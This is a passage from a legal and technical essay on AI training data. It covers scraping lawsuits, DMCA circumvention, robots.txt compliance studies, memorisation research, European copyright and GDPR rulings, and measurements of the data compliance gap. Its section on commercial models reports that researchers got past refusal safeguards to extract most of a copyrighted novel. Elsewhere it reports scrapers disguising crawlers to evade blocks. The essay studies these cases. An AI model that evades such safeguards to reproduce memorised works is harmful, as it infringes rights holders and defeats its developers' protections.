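In May Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed a suit by X on the ground of preemption, the doctrine that the Copyright Act overrides some state-law claims. Better drafting would not fix that problem. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. Alsup reasoned that if X could forbid others to copy those posts, or charge them for it, X would be running a private copyright system that competed with the one Congress enacted, and could prevent copying that fair use allows.

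Reddit also leaves copyright with its users, and its suit against Anthropic raises the same problem. Reddit alleges that Anthropic breached the user agreement by scraping posts to train Claude, and that it ignored robots.txt and limits on the number of requests. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were in substance copyright claims. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* thought Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove.

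Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court on 30 March 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not*. A state claim usually survives preemption if it has an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove beyond unauthorised copying. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) says Thompson found one in Reddit's user agreement, which restricts methods of access and protects the company's technical infrastructure.

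Anthropic raised preemption again in state court in June, as MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) reported. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

Judges disagree on what counts as an extra element. Thompson let Reddit's unjust enrichment claim stand partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Four months later, a New York judge dismissed the equivalent claim in another of Reddit's suits, holding that bypassing a barrier added nothing different in kind.

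The strength of a contract claim may depend on which term the developer broke. A limit on how often a crawler may contact a server protects the server, and would make sense even if nobody owned copyright in the pages. A ban on training governs what someone does with copied text, which is much closer to what copyright covers. Reddit's contract claim therefore looks safer when it rests on access limits than when it rests on training.

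Reddit also alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring Reddit's file, which could be a fraudulent practice under California's unfair competition law. If that argument succeeds, a developer's promise to obey robots.txt could give the file some of the legal force it lacks on its own.

### Getting around a barrier

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if it ordinarily requires visitors, with the copyright owner's authority, to apply some information, process or treatment to reach the work.

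Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, argued that its robots.txt files met this definition and that OpenAI's crawler had circumvented them. Judge Stein rejected both points in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", because a crawler can read the page without a key or password. He also found that ignoring robots.txt isn't circumvention, because it doesn't disable anything.

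Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case in which a court had treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein replied that the file in that case had actually prevented people from viewing archived pages on the Wayback Machine. He also refused to let Ziff Davis replead the claim with more detail on how the industry treats robots.txt. The decision did not affect Ziff Davis's copyright infringement claims. Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that it also leaves the most important questions about robots.txt unanswered, because it covers only this part of the DMCA.

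A CAPTCHA is a stronger candidate. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small program to an unfamiliar visitor's browser and requires certain information in return. An ordinary browser supplies this without the user noticing, but most large automated systems can't. SerpApi, a Texas company that sells data from Google's results, allegedly found ways around SearchGuard within weeks by disguising its requests.

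Excerpts of Reddit posts appear in those results. In October 2025 Reddit sued the data suppliers SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, along with Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool. SerpApi and Perplexity asked Judge Paul Engelmayer to dismiss the claims against them, arguing among other things that SearchGuard can't control access to text that anyone can read. In July 2026 he let most of the DMCA claims go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.

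Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026, though on different grounds. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that the dismissal was permanent for results with no copyrighted content, because the DMCA protects only copyrighted works. For results with licensed pictures, she dismissed the suit because Google had not shown that the owners authorised SearchGuard.

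In August, Google revived its scraping claims against SerpApi, citing contracts with Reddit and two unnamed licensors, as well as its own privacy policy (PPC Land, *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*). SerpApi replied in its brief (2026) that Google had not produced the wording of any of the contracts, and that a duty to prevent "unauthorized access" might only mean keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers.

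Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the amended complaint in November but did not declare the scraping lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. Gonzalez Rogers gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint once more. If it did not, the case would end permanently.

The New York and California rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and Engelmayer distinguished her July ruling because Reddit had described what its contract with Google required. Both judges were deciding only whether a complaint could proceed, so neither has found that circumvention occurred.

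Damages for circumvention run from $200 to $2,500 for each act, and Google estimates that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of requests a day. If a court counted each request as a separate act, 100 million of them would cost SerpApi at least $20 billion, while the company reportedly earns a few million dollars a year.

It is also unclear whether fair use would protect a developer against a circumvention claim. Appeals courts disagree on whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement, and Engelmayer did not have to decide the question. If no connection is required, a developer could win on fair use, as Anthropic and Meta did for training, and still be liable for how its crawler got past a CAPTCHA.

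The Canadian publishers Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in Ontario on 6 October 2026, alleging copyright infringement, breach of their terms of service and circumvention of technical protections. They say Anthropic still scrapes their sites whenever Claude fetches their pages to answer users. Karadeglija (2026), in *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, reported that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment and that no court had tested the allegations. Karadeglija wrote the report for The Canadian Press, one of the plaintiffs.

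### The European code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, including its duty to respect copyright opt-outs. Under its copyright chapter, a developer that signs agrees to:

- run crawlers that follow robots.txt, and comply with other widely adopted machine-readable signals;
- leave paywalls and other technical barriers in place;
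- exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers;
- reduce the risk that its models produce infringing output;
- give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the European Commission's first list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in August 2025. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made none of the copyright commitments. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

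The code makes it harder for signatories to treat robots.txt as optional. But its crawling commitments apply to crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them, not to ready-made datasets from an independent archive. A newspaper whose robots.txt file is ignored can complain to the developer or the Commission, but the code gives it no right to damages.

### How refusal spread, and whether crawlers obey

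The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, conducted the first large study of websites' refusal to allow data collection. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They combined the domains that supplied the most text with a random sample of the rest, and used archived copies to track changes in each site's robots.txt and terms of service.

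Restrictions rose sharply in the year to April 2024. By then, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of those from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, so many sites prohibited crawling in their terms that their robots.txt files still allowed. A crawler that checked only robots.txt would have collected those pages despite the terms.

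Robots.txt gives sites no standard way to allow a page in search results but exclude it from training data, so a site that wants this has to list every AI crawler by name and keep the list current. A site can state the distinction in one sentence in its terms of service, but most crawlers don't read them.

Refusal has since spread further, at least in news. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to almost 60% in May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did so. Crawlers that obey these refusals can therefore collect unreliable news more easily than reliable news.

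Technical barriers have also become more common. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. This helps site owners who don't know how to block crawlers themselves. Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about robots.txt or could not edit it on the service that hosted their work.

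Compliance with robots.txt is harder to measure because crawlers can give false names. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and used server logs to track 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots that give their real names probably comply more than those that don't, so these results may well overstate compliance among crawlers as a whole.

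TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to 13% in the second quarter of 2025. The company benefits when publishers worry about crawlers, and its customers are not a random sample of the web, but the upward trend is consistent with the university's results.

In August 2025, Cloudflare tested whether Perplexity followed robots.txt. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity used another one disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the account.

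None of these tests shows how much refused text ends up in training corpora. Many of the requests come from chatbots looking up a page for a user, and the developer may never train on those pages.

### Where refusal breaks down

When a site opts out after a crawl, the copies already collected remain. C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, and the restrictions of 2024 removed nothing from it. The figures in *Consent in Crisis* therefore show only how much of C4 a developer could no longer collect if it started again and obeyed every robots.txt file.

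European copyright law may give more effect to a refusal made after a page was first collected. If a developer downloads an old Common Crawl archive today, a newspaper that has since opted out can argue that its opt-out applies to the new copy. The developer would answer that the archive it copied from contained no opt-out. The Hamburg appeal court judged LAION's copying by the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy, which suggests that each copy is judged by the circumstances at the time it is made. The ruling does not settle whether an opt-out on one site also covers copies of the article on another.

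A robots.txt file applies only to addresses on the publisher's own site, so it doesn't cover copies of an article elsewhere. If an aggregator republishes a newspaper's report on a bridge and allows crawlers, the newspaper's file has no effect on that copy, though copyright still applies. Reddit is trying to extend its refusal to copies on another site by objecting to the scraping of its posts from Google's pages. It can try this because Google put up a technical barrier and had a contract with Reddit to protect the posts. An unlicensed aggregator that allows crawlers has neither a barrier nor such a contract.

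Platforms also refuse collection on behalf of users who may not object to it. A driver who complained about the detour on a forum might be glad for a model to learn from the post, but the forum's block covers every user. Reddit also licenses posts to Google and OpenAI regardless of what individual authors think of AI. SerpApi argues against Google that Reddit's users own their posts and never authorised SearchGuard. Engelmayer was more receptive to Reddit, whose user agreement gives it broad rights over the posts.

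Reddit's best argument for speaking for its users is that scrapers can keep copies of posts that users later delete. People discuss addiction, fertility and trauma on Reddit partly because they can remove a post later. Engelmayer accepted that keeping such copies could plausibly harm Reddit's reputation. But the argument supports passing deletions on to whoever holds the data more than it supports blocking developers until they pay.

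Blocks also affect people the site never meant to exclude. A newspaper that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to avoid AI training also withholds its pages from the linguists and historians who use Common Crawl. In August 2025 Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from most of its pages because AI companies had been taking posts from the archived copies. European universities have a right to mine pages despite an opt-out, but that right is of little use if the server rejects all automated requests.

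## Whether a trained model contains its training data

A newspaper that starts refusing crawlers today may be too late, because a developer may already have trained a model on its pages and deleted the dataset. If the model contains a copy of the bridge report, copyright law applies to the model, and anyone who stores or distributes the model also stores or distributes that copy. This would be true even if the developer trained the model abroad, because bringing the model into the country would bring in the copy too. If the model contains the resident's name and illness, the GDPR also applies to it. If it contains neither the report nor the resident's details, the law can apply only to the dataset, the training and the model's output.

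*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of particular books particular models hold. It found that both sides in American lawsuits describe language models too simply. Authors tend to describe them as giant copying machines, and developers reply that the models hold only statistical correlations.

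### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction, a narrower term, means getting the model to write the passage out. Extraction is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that nobody has found a way to extract.

In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. An output with one changed comma doesn't count as a match. Researchers testing for near-exact copying instead look for long stretches that match apart from small differences.

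The same prompt can produce different continuations, because a program usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that, after the opening lines of the bridge report, the model gives each of the article's next 50 tokens a probability of 90%. The chance *p* of getting all 50 in one attempt is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance of getting them at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 40% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 1,000. Someone without the article would still not know which of the 1,000 answers was the real text.

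These figures depend on how the program picks tokens. If it always picks the most likely one, the model produces the same passage on every attempt.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if a model had at least a 0.1% (one in 1,000) chance of generating it. To check whether chance could explain such results, they tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one novel, the most likely passage, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion.

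Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. All seven of the largest models in the study had memorised the same famous lines from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which many websites quote. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a Bible passage and part of a Barack Obama speech that appear in one of the test books. Extraction therefore shows that a model has learned certain words, but not which page it learned them from. If the newspaper's bridge report quotes the council's notice, a model could reproduce that quotation without having been trained on the report.

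Larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones, though this does not hold for every book. Training choices also affect how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size had memorised about 4% and 6%.

### Books in open and commercial models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They drew half of the 200 at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they measured coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable passage.

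Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 were extractable. But the model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. That figure was still 43% when the researchers counted only passages that would appear in at least half of attempts to extract them.

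Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, was below 0.4% in every model. That fits the evidence in his case, where tests produced only short fragments. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, so the evidence in court may have understated what Meta's models contained.

These figures are best read as minimums. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. However, a person who needs long stretches of a book to get the next few lines already has much of the book. *Harry Potter* was an exception. Llama 3.1 70B wrote out a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages when researchers supplied only the first few words and, along the way, the chapter numbers.

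Companies that offer models as a service add safeguards against this, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they obtained in near-exact form in one run for each model.

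| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | Yes |

The runs used different settings, so the table does not rank the models. It is also weak evidence of how much GPT-4.1 had memorised, because that model refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by the end of November 2025. The results for Claude still show that a safeguard can hide a memorised book without removing it from the model.

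### Copies of lyrics and photographs

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model is a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, won against OpenAI in Munich. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London rejected this part of Getty's case.

GEMA sued over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in answer to simple questions. The court found that OpenAI's models 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Hogan Lovells explains that the judges read "reproduction" broadly enough to cover lyrics stored as probability values. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the lyrics' tokens often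 had probabilities close to 100%. At that level, the product of the probabilities stays high even over a long passage.

The ruling treats the memorised text and the chatbot's answer as two separate infringements, which CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* calls memorisation and regurgitation. A filter that blocks the answer addresses only regurgitation. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also awarded damages in principle but rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

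OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers building a training dataset, but not training the model. The judges reasoned that a memorised song remains in the model as a copy and is not used for further analysis. The text of the exception gives this some support, since it lets a developer keep copies only as long as mining requires. On this reasoning, a rights holder could object to memorisation without having opted out.

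After dropping its claim about the training itself, Getty argued that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" by making its image model available for download in Britain. British law defines an infringing copy partly by whether making the article in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty reasoned that making the model involved copying its photographs, so the model was an infringing copy even if no photograph remained in it.

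Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point, however briefly. In her view, the model's parameters never contained one, because they are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

That sentence does not necessarily reject the Munich view, because Getty had not alleged the fact that decided the Munich case. Getty did not claim that the model contained any of its photographs, and nobody presented evidence that the model had memorised one. The experts on both sides agreed that the model could produce nearly identical versions of some training images, and they presumed that duplicates in the training data were the main cause. A British claimant who could extract a photograph from a model might therefore still win under Smith's reading of the law.

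Smith also relied on the difference in size between the training data and the model. One dataset used in training was about 220 terabytes, while the model was a 3.44-gigabyte file, far too small to hold all those images. This does not rule out that the model holds some of them, because a file of that size could hold the text of *The Great Gatsby* more than 12,000 times.

Both rulings went to appeal. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues described the Munich ruling as under appeal. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the case could reach the EU's Court of Justice. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new, important and open to reasonable disagreement among lawyers. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in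 November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. A win for Getty would go further than the Munich ruling, because a model could be an infringing copy even if it had memorised nothing.

The Munich court refused to apply the mining exception to training. This is hard to reconcile with Advocate General Szpunar's later, non-binding opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, which discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying during training.

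American courts have so far not accepted that a model is itself an infringing work. Cooper and colleagues think the argument is plausible for Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*, though fair use might excuse the copy. If fair use did not apply, every download of the model could count as distributing the novel. This would treat developers who publish their models more harshly than those who keep them on their own servers, and the researchers see no good policy reason for that. They also doubt that authors can bring such claims as a class, since a model may contain some books but not others.

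### Whether a model contains personal data

Data protection authorities have disagreed on whether a trained model contains personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's authority argued that a large language model does not. Training breaks names and sentences into tokens and turns them into numerical relations, which in the authority's view no longer refer to a particular person. People could therefore exercise their rights over what a chatbot receives and writes, but not over the model. Training on personal data would still have to comply with the GDPR, but a breach during training would not by itself make using the model unlawful.

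The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must assess both likelihoods by considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

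The second condition is hard for a general chatbot to meet. A chatbot that learned a living politician's birthplace in training and correctly tells it to a user seems to fail. A small model that sorts emails by topic might pass. If a model passes and the system processes no other personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer broke the law when collecting the training data.

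Neither document binds a court. Their disagreement matters most when a developer publishes a model for download. Hamburg holds that publishing the model doesn't disclose anyone's data, but the EDPB holds that it may, so the developer would need a legal basis for publication and might have to answer requests for erasure.

### Two premises and three passages

In these disputes, the developers' side often relies on the premise that a model stores only parameters. The opposing premise is that whatever a model can reproduce must be stored in it. "There is nowhere else it could be," Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann write in a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote.

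Llama 3.1 70B consists only of numbers, but it can still contain a copy of *Harry Potter*. A music file also consists only of numbers, which a program turns into sound, and it contains the song. The researchers gave the model only a few words and some chapter numbers, so the rest of the book had to come from the parameters. A developer can point out that no single parameter holds the book and that the same parameters have other uses. The model still contains a copy, although these facts make the copy hard to delete.

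Suppose a thousand pages mention the bridge closure, and the model can describe it in many ways, none of them taken from any one page. The model stores the fact in some sense, but copyright does not protect facts, so the newspaper has no claim. The GDPR, however, protects information about people whatever the wording. If the thousand pages had instead discussed the resident's illness, the model might hold sensitive data about the resident without having memorised a single sentence. Tests that look for exact passages would miss that data.

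The second premise also fails for some facts. If a user mentions that the resident lives near the bridge and asks which town that is, the model can infer it from the bridge's location without having learned anything about the resident. Hamburg's authority is right that a correct answer about a person does not prove that the model holds a record of them. The EDPB treats such inferences as a separate risk.

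The hardest case is a 50-token paragraph of the bridge report that the model produces once in a million attempts. If every passage a model could write counted as stored, a model would contain almost any text, including books nobody has written yet. But this paragraph is ten billion times more likely to appear than the most likely passage from the unseen novel in Cooper and colleagues' control test. The model may well have learned something from the bridge report, although stock phrases in local news could also explain part of the difference.

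A more useful question is how much of the passage the parameters supply beyond the prompt and a general knowledge of English. A court would still have to decide how much is enough. Cooper and colleagues suggest that effort should matter, since a user who runs thousands of prompts to get one copy bears some responsibility for it. But the effort required depends on how the program picks tokens. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the newspaper's 50-token paragraph when tokens are picked at random according to their probabilities, the newspaper would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it once. If that chance arises because the model gives each token a probability of about 76%, a program that always takes the most likely token would produce the paragraph on the first attempt, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose that setting.

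## What models lose when opted-out data is left out

A developer that never trains on the bridge report doesn't have to worry about whether its model contains a copy. It is harder to say what the developer gives up, because the model may learn most of the same things from other pages. Developers and publishers also both have a motive to call refused pages valuable, since developers want access and publishers want payment. Measuring the value of those pages means training at least two models, one with them and one without.

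### The data compliance gap

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "data compliance gap" for the score of a model trained on everything minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained only on permitted data. A positive gap means that respecting refusals lowered the model's score. The gap varies by test and can also change with the size of the model and the amount of training.

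The researchers started from FineWeb-Edu, a version of the FineWeb corpus selected for educational content. They removed pages from sites whose robots.txt files blocked AI crawlers such as GPTBot or CCBot in January 2025, including pages that Common Crawl had copied before the sites blocked them. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and technology, or health. The mix of topics barely changed, though the share of news and science fell a little and the share of personal blogs rose.

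Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. For one model, they also removed data from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate the whole press opting out. They tested the models on ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense. The table includes two of these: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and Winogrande, where the model must pick which of two nouns a pronoun refers to.

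| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU (guessing gives 25) | Winogrande (guessing gives 50) | Average without Winogrande |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Permitted pages | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Permitted pages, no news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The gap on the overall average is −0.3 points, so the model trained on permitted pages did very slightly better. Removing the news publishers as well made almost no difference. (The paper prints 42.6 for that model, but its ten scores actually average 42.75, the same as with the news included.)

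On Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions, the model trained on permitted pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead a model. Removing the news publishers did not lower scores on facts that change over time or on political claims, where newspapers should help most.

The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, the researchers started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and varied only the last 100 billion tokens of training. One version continued on permitted text, and another also received pages from medical sites that refuse crawlers, such as WebMD and Healthline. The version with the medical pages scored 63.0 on questions from biomedical research, compared with 61.4 for the other version, and 46.9 on facts about health and science, compared with 44.5. Adding pages from news sites that refuse crawlers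 brought no consistent benefit.

This doesn't show that medical pages are harder to replace than news pages, because the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion. Some of the gain may also be noise, since adding refused pages on mathematics and science raised the health and science score by 1.1 points.

### How refused text survives

Fan and colleagues attribute the small effect of removing news to republication and to other sources of the same facts. To check for republication, they searched both versions of the corpus for runs of 50 words that also appear on particular sites. In the unfiltered corpus, 0.354% of documents shared such a run with a page from nytimes.com. After the filter removed that site, 0.267% still did, which is three quarters of the original share. In one match, a blog had republished a *New York Times* article on a Google laboratory.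 In another, an entertainment site had quoted at length from an opinion piece.

For the health news site medicalxpress.com, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%, but the site republishes press releases and agency reports. For Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's technical questions, it fell from 0.539% to 0.348%. Most of the remaining matches were passages that users had quoted from elsewhere, including lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A match can therefore come from text that an opted-out site borrowed from somewhere that permits crawling, rather than from a leak of the site's own text.

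*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that rights holders cannot opt out every copy of a work. The *New York Times* matches support this claim.

Filtering reduced copying a little. When the researchers prompted the models with the openings of *New York Times* articles, the longest run of text reproduced by the model trained on permitted pages was about 8% shorter on average than the unfiltered model's. That model also correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the articles, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model and 25% expected from guessing. The 14-question difference between the models could easily be chance, though Fan and colleagues describe it as a loss of specific knowledge.

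### What the experiment can and cannot detect

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the one limited to permitted pages trained on other pages in place of the refused ones. This controls for the amount of training data, so the comparison tests the effect of which pages a model trains on.

The main weakness is that the models are small. Their scores of 32% on MMLU are not far above guessing. On CommonsenseQA, another of the ten tests, they scored 20.8% and 20.2%, and guessing among its five answers gives 20%. If both models are guessing, their scores will be about the same no matter how much data was left out of one model's training.

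Scores also vary too much between runs for a small gap to be measurable. The models' Winogrande scores differ by 5.3 points, and there is no obvious reason why withholding web pages should make a model better at resolving pronouns. Excluding that test changes the gap from −0.3 to +0.3. The results make a large loss on these tests unlikely at this scale, but they can't distinguish a loss of half a point from none.

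Using small models to compare training corpora is defensible. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on Armenian language models, relies on earlier findings that a corpus that beats another at small scale usually does so at larger scale too. But this helps only if the small models are good enough to show a difference, and a developer still can't tell from it how large the gap will be at larger scale.

Fan and colleagues also defined compliance narrowly. They respected robots.txt files as of January 2025, and more sites have opted out since. They did not apply terms of service, which restrict much more text than robots.txt files do. Their corpus also favoured educational pages, so it may have contained less news than an ordinary crawl.

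Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with larger models. Several of the same researchers helped build *Apertus* (2025), a larger model trained with the same kind of retroactive filter, but the gap can't be calculated without an unfiltered version of the model.

### How much 8% of the tokens is worth

A scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, can estimate the effect of quantity at a scale that academics cannot afford to test. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

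L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove.

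Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens and refusals remove 8%, leaving 13.8 trillion. Only the last term changes, rising from 0.0840 to 0.0860, so the loss increases by about 0.002. This is equivalent to the model giving the correct next token a probability of 9.98% instead of 10%.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the program used to fit the original coefficients had stopped too early and that the published figures were rounded too coarsely. With the paper's corrected last term, 2085.43/D^0.3658, the same cut raises the loss by only about 0.001. The original experiments also used at most 500 billion tokens, so applying the formula to 15 trillion is a long extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly extrapolates better.

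Still, the estimate would have to be far too low for leaving out this data to matter. Terms of service restricted 45% of the C4 corpus in 2024. By the 2022 formula, removing that share of a developer's 15 trillion tokens would raise the loss by about 0.015. Final losses differed by up to 0.05 when several Norwegian teams trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data with different equipment, according to *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The developer would have to remove about 81% of its tokens to raise the loss that much.

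Larger sources refuse collection more often, but the formula treats all tokens alike, as if refusals removed pages at random. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites the finding in *Consent in Crisis* that 26.5% of the 2,000 domains supplying the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) showed how much the choice of text can matter. They trained a small English model further on different versions of a Persian web corpus and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with five similar answers to choose from.

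| Text removed from the Persian corpus | Share of tokens removed | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences, sparing those about the tested facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |

A model with no Persian training scored 26.0%. Removing 0.61% of the text did far more damage than removing 7.79% at random. The test is deliberately extreme, since the researchers deleted exactly what they later asked about. Real refusals are somewhere in between, because they aren't random but rarely remove every mention of a subject.

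### Books and newspapers

Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities trained models with 7 billion parameters, with and without protected books and newspapers controlled by publishers. Adding all the protected text improved the average result across 28 Norwegian tasks by 6.73%.

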